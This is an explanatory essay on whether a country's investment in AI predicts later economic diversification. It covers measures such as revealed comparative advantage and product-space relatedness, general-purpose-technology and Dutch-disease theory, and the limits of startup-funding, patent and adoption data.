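# Does a country's investment in AI predict later diversification into other sectors? The evidence, and the case for AI as a general-purpose technology

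## The question and the terms it rests on

Economic diversification is a country's move into goods and services in which it did not specialize before. Governments have long pursued it, and many now hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will speed it up. *AI specialization for pathways of economic diversification* (Mishra, Koopman and colleagues, 2023) compared private investment in AI with the exports of about 80 countries and concluded that countries which invest in AI "subsequently develop capabilities in other sectors". That could be true in a weak sense or a strong one, and the strong one needs much better evidence.

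The attraction is greatest for countries that depend on a few raw materials. According to *Diversifying economies in a world of accelerated digitalization* (2024), from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, 85 percent of the least developed countries earn at least 60 percent of their goods-export revenue from commodities, compared with 13 percent of advanced economies. At the present pace, the average commodity-dependent country would need 190 years to halve the gap between itself and countries that are not commodity-dependent. In the World Bank's *Artificial intelligence (AI) can help developing economies diversify*, Saurabh Mishra and Andrea Zaccaria, who also worked on the 2023 study, explain that an economy with many exports, like a portfolio with many securities, withstands shocks better.

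More than 75 countries had a national AI strategy by the time the study came out, and some governments justify theirs as a way to diversify their economies. Oman, an oil exporter, is running an "Artificial Intelligence Economics" initiative to speed up economic diversification, according to the Oman Observer (2025). The approved projects include a national center for virtual health.

### Why AI, and whose AI

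People expect investment in AI to help a country diversify into other sectors because they class AI with electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology. The usual definition of the term comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who set out three criteria in the 1990s. A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors, keeps getting better or cheaper for its users, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Cheap electric power, for example, made possible the home refrigerator and industrial-scale aluminum smelting.

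A general-purpose technology is widely used, keeps improving, and leads to inventions in the sectors that use it. The inventions matter most for diversification. LED bulbs are used in many factories and have improved for years, but a shirt factory that installs them still makes shirts. Whether AI has all three traits is an empirical question that the label doesn't settle.

The inventions also happen among users, which complicates a claim about investors. AI investment is money that goes into building AI: funding for startups, data centers, chips, or research and development. Mishra and colleagues count only private funding. AI adoption is the use of AI by firms or people, wherever it was built. Mishra and Zaccaria mention KUKA, a German firm whose robots combine several AI functions and work in car, aircraft and electronics plants in many countries. If those robots helped a supplier in Mexico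 start making ship parts, Mexico would have diversified, but not because of its own AI investment.

Some governments now plan separately for building AI capacity and for adopting AI. Canada's strategy of June 2026 includes both a public AI supercomputer and a target of raising AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026). Saudi Arabia spent much of the past decade on data centers and cloud infrastructure. Industry leaders there now say that access to the technology is no longer the main problem, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia moves from AI investment to implementation* (2026).

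### What counts as diversifying

Even specialists find "diversification" hard to define. The World Bank often calls for it in its programs but struggles to define it, a concern the Bank's own evaluators have raised. A World Bank (2022) guidance note tries to address this by distinguishing trade diversification (new or better exports, or new markets) from a rebalancing of output across domestic sectors.

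"Diversification" is also ambiguous, and this causes more problems when people compare studies. It can mean entry into something new, or a more even spread of output or exports. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a country's exports are 60 percent oil and 40 percent cloth. It starts to export furniture, and in the same years an oil boom changes the mix to 80 percent oil, 10 percent cloth and 10 percent furniture. The country has diversified in the first sense, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the shares, has risen from 0.52 to 0.66. The claim about AI concerns entry, so an index of evenness can miss the predicted effect.

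To decide whether a country has entered a good, economists need a test of specialization. The usual one is revealed comparative advantage (RCA), which the economist Béla Balassa introduced in 1965:

RCA = (the good's share in the country's exports) ÷ (the good's share in world exports)

Suppose a country exports 10 billion dollars' worth of goods and services, of which fish accounts for 500 million, or 5 percent. World exports total 20 trillion dollars, of which fish accounts for 800 billion, or 4 percent. The country's RCA in fish is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. By convention, an RCA above 1 counts as specialization, so this country specializes in fish.

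Now the country opens a new oil field, and its oil exports rise from 6 billion dollars to 12 billion, bringing its total exports to 16 billion. Fish exports are still 500 million, but they are now only about 3.1 percent of the total, so the RCA drops to 0.78. By this measure, the country no longer specializes in fish, even though it exports as much fish as before. Conversely, when oil revenue collapses, a country can cross the threshold in several goods at once and appear to diversify.

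The same formula works for AI investment, with the fields of AI in place of goods. Because RCA measures the mix of a country's investment and not the amount, Mishra and colleagues point out, a country that puts a small sum into one field and nothing into the others will look highly specialized. Suppose farming takes 2 percent of the world's AI investment. A country whose entire AI sector is one farming startup with 2 million dollars has an RCA of 50 in farming. A country that invests 5 billion dollars in AI, with 50 million of it in farming, has an RCA of 0.5.

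### Relatedness and complexity

Countries do not enter new goods at random. *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues, 2007) measures how close 775 traded goods are to one another, based only on how often the same countries specialize in both goods of a pair. If 20 countries specialize in shirts, 15 in trousers and 12 in both, then a shirt exporter has a 0.6 chance of also specializing in trousers, and a trouser exporter has a 0.8 chance of also specializing in shirts. The proximity of the two goods is the lower number, 0.6. This measure doesn't show why goods go together. The reason could be shared skills or shared infrastructure. For example, a cold store built for one kind of fruit can serve another, but an oil pipeline is useless for fresh fruit.

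The resulting map, which Hidalgo and colleagues call the product space, has a dense core of machinery, metal products and chemicals, and a sparse periphery where most poor countries sit. Relatedness is the general term for how close a new activity is to what a place already does. Hidalgo and colleagues counted a country as entering a good if its RCA rose from below 0.5 in 1990 to above 1 in 1995, so the fish exporter that slips to 0.78 and recovers does not count. Relatedness predicts entry fairly well. Over five years, a country has almost no chance of entering a good when the nearest one it specializes in is at proximity 0.1, and about a 15 percent chance at proximity 0.8. For 79 percent of goods, the countries that entered already specialized in more of the neighboring goods than the countries that did not.

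The hope is that AI is closely related to many goods, so that a country good at AI can easily move into producing them. But relatedness is also the benchmark, so a forecast of new exports that uses AI investment should have to beat one based only on what the country already exports.

In *The policy implications of economic complexity*, Hidalgo (2023) compares relatedness to machine-learning recommender systems and warns against simply targeting whatever is nearest on the map. He also counts AI among the "stereotypical global champions" in which not every region can compete.

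The economic complexity index uses the same trade data to give each country a score. *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Hausmann, 2009) explains the rationale by comparing a country to a bucket of Lego. The pieces are capabilities that a country cannot import, such as particular skills, regulation and infrastructure, and a country can make a product only if it has every capability the product requires. These capabilities cannot be observed directly, but the products a country makes give evidence of them. A country with many capabilities makes many products, including some that few other countries can make.

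The method first counts how many goods a country specializes in and how many countries share each of those goods. Malaysia and Pakistan each specialize in 104 goods, but an average of 18 countries export each of Malaysia's goods, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's. This suggests that Malaysia has a wider range of productive capabilities. The method then repeats the averaging, so that a country also gets credit for making goods that diversified countries make. Hidalgo and Hausmann found that these scores rise with income, and that countries with more complexity than their income would suggest tend to grow faster afterwards.

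The complexity index is a proxy with known mathematical problems. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* (2015) explains that the meaning of the scores switches between odd and even rounds of averaging, that later rounds are hard to interpret, and that the procedure eventually converges on a trivial result. A country can also raise its complexity score by abandoning common goods without moving into anything new, so a link between AI investment and higher complexity does not by itself show diversification.

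### The income problem

Diversification changes with income, regardless of AI. In *Stages of Diversification*, Imbs and Wacziarg (2003) found that as countries grow richer, they first spread their activity more evenly across sectors and then, fairly late in development, begin to specialize again. Sectoral concentration therefore follows a U-shaped curve as income per person rises.

Later work casts some doubt on the right-hand side of that U. In *Stages of Diversification Revisited*, a background paper for the World Bank's World Development Report 2024, Bahar, Bustos and Yıldırım reproduced the original result, but when they excluded countries rich in natural resources, the U became an L, with concentration falling as income rose and then staying low. Finer data also weakened the upturn. Still without the resource-rich countries, their Herfindahl-Hirschman index turned upward at an income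 of about $23,400 per person when exports were grouped into broad categories, and at about $55,000 when they were split into nearly 5,000 products. Of the 23 economies that have climbed from the lower half of the income distribution into the top quarter since the 1960s, about half became more specialized on the way. In *Revisiting Economic Diversification*, Assem, Gatti and Lederman (2024) still find a U, but it comes mainly from differences between countries and much less from change within them, so it is a poor guide to what any single country will do as it grows.

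Rich countries receive most of the world's AI investment, so income is a confounder, a third factor that can make AI investment and diversification move together even if neither affects the other. Income is hard to control for because its relationship with diversification may be U-shaped or L-shaped. A regression that includes income only as a straight line will fit either shape badly, and the part of the relationship it misses can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

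### Association, prediction, causation

One of the pairs that Mishra and colleagues link is robotic automation and machinery, and it will do to separate three claims.

Association is the weakest claim. In a given year, countries whose AI investment leans toward robotics also tend to specialize in machinery exports. The same pattern would appear if robotics helped machinery makers, if machinery makers funded robotics, or if rich countries did both.

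Investment in AI predicts later diversification if it improves a forecast made without it. For example, robotics investment in 2012 predicts entry into machinery by 2017 if it improves a forecast based on a country's income, size and existing exports. A country that already specialized in machinery in 2012 and still does in 2017 has not entered a new sector, and one that already exported many related goods was likely to enter machinery anyway.

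Investment causes diversification if some countries that entered machinery would have stayed out without it. Investment can predict diversification without causing it. Suppose a carmaker announces a large plant, and investors fund local robotics startups in the hope that they will sell to it. The investment comes first and predicts the later exports very well, but the plant would have opened without it. It would be better evidence of causation if a government awarded robotics grants by lottery among similar regions and the winners then entered more new industries than the losers.

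Mishra and colleagues describe the links they find between AI investment and exports as a "time-delayed correlation", though elsewhere they write of AI investments "leading to" new specializations. They computed links only from AI to exports, because they treat AI as a means of increasing exports. Their method therefore cannot detect links in the other direction, such as machinery exporters later funding robotics.

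### From investment to exports

For AI investment to cause diversification in the way governments hope, the money has to lead to use, the use to a new capability, and the capability to new exports. Any of these steps can fail. Investment may not lead to use at home. A data center can serve foreign customers, and Canada, with three national AI institutes, still had adoption of only about 12 percent when it launched its strategy. Use may not create a new capability either. Mishra and colleagues suggest that AI might help Bangladesh, which depends on garments. But if its factories used image recognition to find flaws in cloth, they might make the same shirts more cheaply, and Bangladesh would then depend on garments even more. A new capability may also not show up in export figures, because it serves the home market or because competitors have acquired it too. If machinery makers everywhere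 adopt the same AI at the same pace, they may all export more without changing any country's RCA in machinery.

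## Theory: why AI investment might widen an economy, or narrow it

The hope that AI will bring a country new exports goes back to a model of how one technology can lead to inventions in many industries. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) describes a producer that improves a technology and many industries that buy it, as the makers of hearing aids, radios and computers bought transistors. Economists usually cite the 1995 journal version.

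### The producer and its users

The producer chooses how much to spend on improving the technology, and each using industry chooses how much to spend on its own research. Innovational complementarity connects the two choices. The better the technology, the more a user gains from its own research, and the more research the users do, the more the producer gains from improving the technology. In symbols, let z be the quality of the technology, T the technical level of one using industry, and π that industry's earnings before research costs. Then

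∂²π / ∂z∂T > 0

which means that a given rise in T is worth more when z is higher.

Electric motors are an example. A steam engine drove a whole factory through shafts and belts, so the machines had to be close to it. Small electric motors let owners put each machine where it was most useful for the work. Much of the gain came from these new layouts, which factories had to work out for themselves, rather than from cheaper energy.

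When each side's investment pays only if the other side invests too, both can get stuck. Suppose an AI firm and a country's shipyards can each invest 3 million dollars, the firm in ship-design software and the yards in learning to build with it. Each earns 5 million if both invest, and nothing if only one does. The net gains, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Shipyards invest | Shipyards do not invest |
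|---|---|---|
| **AI firm invests** | AI firm 2, shipyards 2 | AI firm −3, shipyards 0 |
| **AI firm does not invest** | AI firm 0, shipyards −3 | AI firm 0, shipyards 0 |

The shipyards should invest if they expect the AI firm to invest, and hold back otherwise. The AI firm faces the same choice, so both sides may end up with 2 million each or with nothing.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's main result is that investment is too low even without this trap, when everyone reaches the best outcome possible without cooperating. Suppose that both sides have invested, and the shipyards could spend another 3 million on a new way of assembling hulls. This would earn them 2 million, and because they would buy more software, it would also earn the AI firm 2 million. Together the two would gain 1 million, but the shipyards would lose 1 million, so they don't make the investment.

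This spillover runs both ways between producer and users, and no price removes it. If the AI firm sells at cost, users keep the full return on their research, but the firm earns nothing by improving its product. A higher price rewards the firm but takes part of the users' return. Users also create spillovers for one another. When shipyards buy more AI, the AI firm has more reason to improve it, and hospitals and farms get the better version without having paid for the shipyards' research. Each industry gains when the others invest more, but none counts the benefit to the others when it sets its own budget.

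Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the result "too little, too late" innovation. It also limits how far the technology spreads. An industry adopts the technology only if doing so is profitable, so more industries adopt it as quality rises and the price falls. When everyone invests too little, the industries for which AI would be barely worthwhile don't adopt it.

People expect a general-purpose technology to diversify an economy because many industries can use it, but the model does not show that it leads to new exports. An industry that uses the technology may put its research into an old product or a new one. Computer chips, for example, improved cars and also made the personal computer possible.

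### Where the gains arise

The model doesn't include countries. An industry's only link to the AI producer is that it buys the product, and it can buy from abroad, as the Mexican supplier did with KUKA's robots. Someone comparing the two countries' AI investment with their later diversification would conclude that investment doesn't help, even though AI caused the diversification.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect a dollar of research on the technology itself to bring a higher total return than a dollar spent in any one industry that uses it, because every user benefits. That return is spread across all users, so a country whose industries make up 2 percent of them might receive only a small part of it, which could weaken the case for its government to fund AI.

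The World Bank's recent advice to developing countries fits this reasoning. According to its *World Development Report 2026* (2026), they don't need to build trillion-dollar models, but they must adapt the AI tools they import to local languages and institutions. In the model, that adaptation is the users' own research. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) recommends that countries first adopt AI, then adapt it, and only over time move toward developing frontier AI.

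Building AI at home might still help. In a second version of the model, the producer and the users take turns investing, and each invests less when it is harder to predict what the other will do next. Personal computer makers could start designing around Intel's next chip before it existed, but only as far as Intel was willing to tell them about it. Intel made other computer components partly to learn what its next chip should do. If firms exchange this sort of information more easily within a country, AI firms will help domestic industries more than foreign customers. The model does not establish whether they do. If distance doesn't matter, a country's AI adoption should predict diversification, but its AI investment should not.

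Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, also separates producing from using in a paper on productivity that MS2Discovery (2026), a Canadian research institute, summarizes. In his account, AI raises productivity among those who develop software and other innovations, and it helps the rest of the economy get more from software, data and similar assets. His central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labor productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. These figures rest on assumptions drawn from recent investment trends, and productivity can rise without any new exports. The gains may also come late. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Helpman and Trajtenberg, shows that output can fall while users build what they need to go with a new technology.

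### AI as a way of inventing

AI may also change how people invent. The economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing, because crossing corn lines let breeders produce many varieties, each suited to a particular place. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, apply the idea to deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from large amounts of data. They compare it to optical lenses, which improved eyesight as spectacles and opened new fields of science as microscopes and telescopes.

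A research tool can change how people invent without being a general-purpose technology. Genetically engineered mice, for example, transformed biomedical research but are no use in aerospace engineering. Cockburn and colleagues think deep learning may be both a tool that changes research and a general-purpose technology. They expect robotics to replace workers in many industries without doing much to change research. Mishra and colleagues report a link between robotic automation and machinery. Robots might well strengthen a country's machinery industry, but if they do little to change research, there is less reason to expect them to lead the country into distant fields.

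Better research tools might help a country enter a field far from its own. Such a country normally lacks people who know the field, and the amount they have to learn grows as knowledge accumulates, a problem economists call the burden of knowledge. Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that this burden may not hold back an AI that can take in far more of what is known than any person can. A firm with such an AI could start in a new field with fewer specialists. The country's existing know-how would then matter less, so relatedness would predict entry less well than it used to.

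Cockburn and colleagues describe Atomwise, a startup that used neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs, then applied the same approach to pesticides and crop diseases. This was a small move because drugs and pesticides are both chemicals, whereas a garment exporter would have no comparable way into chemicals.

Aghion and colleagues also model how much AI could speed up research. They treat research as a set of tasks that can't replace one another, so that faster data analysis doesn't make up for a lack of experiments. If AI takes over some tasks once and for all, researchers move to the remaining ones and the level of knowledge rises, but in the standard case its long-run growth rate doesn't. If AI keeps taking over a constant share of what remains, the growth rate rises too:

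growth of ideas = (growth from automation + growth in the number of researchers) ÷ (1 − φ)

Here φ measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. If φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, ideas grow by 2 percent a year. If automation adds another percentage point to the growth of research effort, ideas grow by 4 percent a year.

The formula covers the total stock of ideas and doesn't predict which fields will grow. But Aghion and colleagues also consider what happens if AI makes existing products easy to copy. Companies may then put more effort into new product lines, where they have fewer imitators, though they may give up on innovation if copying becomes too easy. Aghion and colleagues expect this search for new products to happen mainly in rich countries, which can afford the best AI, while poorer countries spend their research effort on catching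 up. By this reasoning, AI would widen the economies that are already the most diversified.

AI also can't supply everything a new industry needs. Good ideas may become scarce in a field, and AI may then make researchers better at finding them without adding to the supply. Aghion and colleagues compare this to improving the fishermen, which "wouldn't change what is in the pond". Progress with AI methods also depends on access to large, detailed datasets, according to Cockburn and colleagues, and established companies may keep these to themselves. Hidalgo and Hausmann compare the capabilities a country needs to Lego pieces, and a country that gets its missing knowledge from AI may still lack another piece, such as a port.

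### When AI takes away an export

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could leave some developing countries worse off in absolute terms, even as the world gets richer. Many of these countries export goods that rely on cheap labor or natural resources, and AI may reduce the demand for both.

In their model of labor, a poor country makes labor-intensive goods and sells them to rich countries, which combine them with capital. World output is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labor, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. A labor-saving innovation raises α. Suppose there are 2 units of capital for each unit of labor and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output then rises from 100 to about 107, but labor's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, so its income falls from 60 to about 54. A country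 that earns its income from labor becomes about 11 percent poorer.

The result reverses if capital is abundant enough. With 10 units of capital per unit of labor, the same change raises world output from 100 to about 126, and labor gets 63. Starting from 0.4, a small rise in α hurts labor only if there are fewer than about 5.3 units of capital per unit of labor. Over time, more productive capital also leads people to build more of it, and in the simplest version of the model workers end up better off. They may not if land or natural resources are scarce, because the owners of those resources can capture the gains.

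AI could deprive poor countries of the simple manufacturing that would start their diversification. South Korea, like other East Asian economies, went into manufacturing, although advisers told it half a century ago to stick to growing rice. The region began with simple goods that needed cheap labor and moved on to more complex ones. If machines elsewhere can make those simple goods just as cheaply, a poor country may never get the first factories from which to learn. Since countries mostly start making goods close to those they already make, it might not move on to more complex goods either.

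A country's garment exports could collapse whether or not it invests in AI. Trade data could even make the collapse look like successful diversification, because losing those exports raises the country's revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in everything else it sells.

Korinek and Stiglitz treat these outcomes as uncertain and stress how much experts disagree about the pace of AI. They argue that governments should prepare even if the chance of significant labor-saving innovation were only 10 percent. They think China has changed enough to be among the winners. For other countries, they recommend steering toward technologies that create work, including AI that helps farmers make decisions suited to their soil and weather, and toward exports of services such as tourism. They also mention call centers and image labeling, but warn that services that are easy to outsource may also be easy to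 automate.

### Booms that squeeze other exports

Successful AI investment could also narrow an economy. *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982) analyzes "Dutch disease", in which a boom in one export industry hurts the others, as natural gas did in the Netherlands. Its model has a booming export sector, a manufacturing sector, and services that only local people buy. World markets set export prices, and local demand sets the price of services.

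The boom hurts manufacturing in two ways. First, the booming sector offers higher wages and draws workers away, which Corden and Neary call the resource movement effect. Second, people have more money and spend some of it on services, which raises service prices and leads service firms to compete for workers too. They call this the spending effect. Local prices and wages rise relative to world prices, which economists call a rise in the real exchange rate. Consider a furniture maker who sells a chair abroad for 100 dollars and pays 60 dollars in wages and 30 for everything else. If wages rise by 20 percent, the chair costs 102 dollars to make. A barber could charge more, but the furniture maker can't, because foreign customers would buy their chairs elsewhere.

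Corden and Neary had oil and gas in mind, but they wrote that their analysis applies equally to new technology. With AI, the scarce resource could be engineers, electricity or capital. Investment is large enough for this to matter. The five largest US technology firms had capital expenditure of 380 billion dollars in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). Goldman Sachs economists already see data centers taking construction workers and equipment from other projects, but have found little effect on other companies' borrowing so far (Axios, 2026, *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*).

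The effect of AI on other sectors depends on the kind of investment. If a booming sector uses few local resources, as British oil did, most of the harm to other sectors comes through the spending of income from the boom. A foreign-owned data center with a small staff adds little to local incomes, so this effect should be weak, but the data center may still take electricity that a smelter needs. Corden and Neary also find that a boom need not shrink manufacturing when both capital and labor can move between sectors.

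East Asia's chip exporters show some symptoms of Dutch disease. The currencies of South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia have outperformed those of countries less exposed to US spending on AI, according to Semafor's *Asian currencies boosted by AI exports* (2026). An analyst's note in WealthBriefingAsia adds that the boom has masked weak performance in most other exports in Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, though weak demand abroad could explain that without any squeeze from chips. Whether Taiwan has Dutch disease is disputed. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that it doesn't, because movements of foreign capital explain the exchange rate, but also complains that technology wages have pulled far ahead of wages elsewhere in the economy. These countries sell hardware for AI that others are building, so a country can face these pressures without investing much in AI itself.

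In Corden and Neary's model, nothing would stop the furniture makers from coming back after a boom. In reality, they may have lost their skilled workers and customers by then. Economists quoted by Fortune (2026) worry that the AI boom could be a "short-term blip" for Southeast Asia, which supplies less advanced parts. Countries in that position could lose some of their old exports during the boom and the new ones after it.

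### Winner-take-most markets

AI costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, so a single company can serve a huge market. Korinek and Stiglitz expect similar concentration among countries, with a few "superstar countries" collecting most of the profits. Cockburn and colleagues add that an early leader may gain a lasting advantage from its data alone, though in 2019 they still saw many new companies entering.

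Such markets also encourage too much investment. *The AI investment race (2026)*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the AI boom as a race in which firms invest more than the benefits to society justify. If ten firms have an equal chance of winning a market worth 100 billion dollars, spending 8 billion is a sensible bet for each of them. But if the other nine would have developed the product anyway, one firm's 8 billion may add very little for society. A country whose firms lose the race will have high AI investment and no new exports, while the winning country's exports may become heavily concentrated in AI.

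Market power can also limit how widely AI spreads. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a seller that charges well above cost makes AI unprofitable for some industries. Breaking up the seller wouldn't fully solve this, since a firm that has to sell at cost has no reason to improve its product.

Several of these mechanisms can operate in one country at once, so an average effect near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions. To tell them apart, researchers need different data:

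| Mechanism | What it predicts for later diversification | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Industries innovate around AI | New exports where firms use AI, wherever it was built | AI adoption by industry, then new products and exports |
| AI producers and users learn from each other at home | New exports mainly in industries close to domestic AI firms | Joint projects and purchases, at home and from abroad |
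| AI makes research easier | Entry into fields far from existing specialties | Use of AI in research, and the relatedness of new patents and exports |
| AI replaces cheap labor or resources | Poor exporters lose goods and miss first steps | Prices and volumes of their exports, not RCA alone |
| An AI boom draws in resources and raises costs | Other exports shrink and fewer new ones appear | Wages, power prices, real exchange rates and the volume of other exports |
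| A few firms win most of the market | The winners' exports concentrate in AI, and the losers gain little | Market shares, and payments across borders for AI |

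## What the data on AI investment and on sectors measure

National accounts do not yet report AI investment separately, so researchers who want to link it to diversification use proxies: startup funding, data center spending, patents, composite scores, or surveys of who uses AI. A country can rank near the top on one of these measures and far down on another.

### Money raised by startups

The most widely used figures come from the data company Quid, which supplies them to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Quid holds profiles of more than 8 million companies from two commercial databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase, and uses Crunchbase to fill gaps, especially for young startups. According to Stanford HAI, Quid searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning"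 or "deep learning" and keeps companies that have raised more than 1.5 million dollars. That threshold is not adjusted for inflation, according to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2025), so a startup now needs less real money to meet it than in 2013.

On this measure, private investors put 344.7 billion dollars into AI companies in 2025. The United States received 285.9 billion, or 83 percent, compared with 12.4 billion for China and 5.9 billion for the United Kingdom. Only 14 countries attracted more than 1 billion.

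The private investment data's biggest omission is public money. Chinese state investment funds put an estimated 184 billion dollars into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, while Quid's total for private investment in China from 2013 to 2025 is 131.8 billion. The two figures cover different years and may overlap, so they can't be added together, but the private figure alone clearly understates AI investment in China. The omission is smaller elsewhere. The US government spent about 20.4 billion dollars on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and European governments committed about 3.7 billion in contracts.

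Quid's figures also miss what established companies spend on their own AI. If a bank hires 200 engineers to build a fraud detector, the spending isn't counted because no startup raises money. A Chilean retailer's subscription to an American AI service isn't counted either. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes research and development, data, and equipment. It estimates US investment in AI research and development at about 90 billion euros.

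A keyword search can also wrongly include or exclude companies. It may count a delivery company that advertises "AI-powered" routes and miss a maker of machine-vision cameras that calls them "automated inspection."

Finally, Quid assigns each company to the country of its headquarters. A startup with its head office in San Francisco, its engineers in Warsaw and its customers in Kenya adds only to the US figure. This is a serious problem for claims about diversification, because the new skills and products might appear in Poland or Kenya.

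Some reports use a larger number, "corporate investment", which reached 581.7 billion dollars in 2025. It includes 214.4 billion dollars of mergers and acquisitions, which transfer ownership of companies and don't necessarily create anything new.

### Data centers and chips

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes data centers as the backbone of AI. Large technology companies pay for many of them directly, so figures on startup funding leave out most of this spending. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) finds a different flaw in each of the public US figures. Companies report their capital expenditure every quarter, but the totals include spending unrelated to AI and leave out data centers that the companies lease. The Census Bureau tracks data center construction, but most of a data center's value is in the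 equipment inside. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US national accounts, tracks investment in computers, but its figures include ordinary office machines.

Some researchers estimate AI investment by extending the spending trend from before 2023 and attributing everything above it to AI. Suppose computer investment had been growing by 5 billion dollars a year and reached 100 billion in 2022. The trend would put it at 120 billion in 2026, so if it actually reached 200 billion, the method would attribute 80 billion to AI. The estimate becomes less reliable each year, because other things also move spending away from the old trend.

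Company accounts and construction statistics attribute the same investment to different countries. Microsoft has pledged 17.5 billion dollars for AI infrastructure in India, which will appear in the accounts of an American company and in India's construction statistics. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so part of the world's AI investment appears as Taiwanese exports.

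Adding data-center spending to startup funding doesn't give a total either, because it counts some of the money twice. AI startups spend much of the money they raise on renting computing power, and the cloud companies they rent from use that income to build data centers.

### Patents

Patent counts measure inventions rather than money invested, and they cover universities and established companies as well as startups. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) uses AI patents that the Stanford team identified in the European Patent Office's worldwide database. The team searched both by keyword and by the codes that patent offices assign, because the codes lag behind new technology and keywords bring in false matches. From 2010 to 2023, applicants in China received 220,463 AI patents, compared with 80,371 for applicants in the United States and 16,689 for applicants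 in the European Union.

Which country leads in AI patents depends on whether one counts the patents or the citations to them. China received 74 percent of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12 percent. But of the citations that later patents make to AI patents, 52 percent go to US patents and 30 percent to Chinese ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, because inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country.

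Patents are also hard to assign to countries and sectors. If the French subsidiary of an American company files a patent, it counts as French when classified by applicant and American when classified by parent company. Multinationals hold 56 percent of AI patents, so the choice of classification matters. The applicant's industry doesn't show which industry will use the invention. Santarlasci and colleagues can't tell whether manufacturers patent AI for their own factories or to sell it to others.

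A country's existing industries might shape its AI research, which is the reverse of the effect governments hope for. Denmark's AI patents cluster in energy and wind technology, and Denmark was making wind turbines long before the current AI boom. Its established industry probably steered its AI research, at least at first.

### Composite scores and surveys of use

Composite indices combine many indicators into one score. The Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise Media started in 2019, covers investment, innovation and implementation. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, skills and labor policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. The IMF's index measures readiness, so a country can score well without having invested in AI.

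The weights in such an index can decide the ranking. Suppose country A scores 90 on investment and 30 on use, and country B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 55. If use counts twice as much as investment, B leads by about 57 to 50. The IMF's index also includes integration into the world economy, which is another drawback for research on diversification. More integrated countries may enter new export markets more easily anyway, so the index could predict new exports even if AI had no part in them.

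Adoption surveys measure where people use AI, regardless of who built it, which fits the idea that users make most of the inventions. But estimates of how many people use AI vary widely. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute puts the share of people using AI in the United States at 28.3 percent in late 2025. Another estimate in the same Stanford report, from a survey of American adults, puts use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at 56 percent. Among organizations that McKinsey surveyed worldwide, 88 percent used AI in at least one business function.

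These numbers are also a poor measure of how much people use AI. An engineer who works with it all day and someone who has tried it once may both count as users. Soto and colleagues report that use remains shallow even where many firms have adopted AI. Adoption rises strongly with income per person, so it has the same income problem as investment.

### How far the rankings disagree

The 2026 figures from Stanford HAI give very different pictures of who leads:

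| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 (billion dollars) | AI patents per 100,000 people, 2024 | People using AI, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 (1st) | 4.7 (4th) | 28.3% (24th) |
| China | 12.4 (2nd) | 7.0 (3rd) | outside the top 30 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 (3rd) | 0.6 (11th) | 38.9% (8th) |
| Singapore | 1.8 (11th) | 1.3 (6th) | 60.9% (2nd) |
| South Korea | 1.8 (12th) | 14.3 (1st) | 30.7% (18th) |
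| United Arab Emirates | under 1.0 (outside the top 15) | outside the top 15 | 64.0% (1st) |

Eleven countries are in both the top 15 for private AI investment and the top 30 for AI use. Among them, the rank correlation between the two measures is exactly zero (1 would mean the same order on both, and −1 the reverse order). The other four countries in the top 15 for investment, China, India, Saudi Arabia and Japan, are outside the top 30 for use, and adding them at the bottom of the use ranking leaves the correlation at about zero. Investment per person has a higher correlation with use, about 0.6 across all 15 countries, mainly because China, India and Japan attract little investment per person and also rank low on use. Among the eleven countries in both rankings, it is still close to zero.

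A study of AI investment and a study of AI adoption may measure quite different things, especially if the first uses total investment. If only one finds a link with diversification, the other doesn't refute that finding.

### What export and industry figures can show

Customs records are the best data on diversification. Most countries report their goods exports under a common classification of more than 5,000 products, so a new export shows up quickly. However, the records give the full value of each export, including imported parts. If a country imports 90 dollars' worth of chips and other parts, assembles them into a server and exports it for 100 dollars, its exports rise by 100 dollars. It may seem to have entered a high-technology industry, although it added only 10 dollars of value. This problem is worse in studies of AI because AI hardware moves through several countries in this way.

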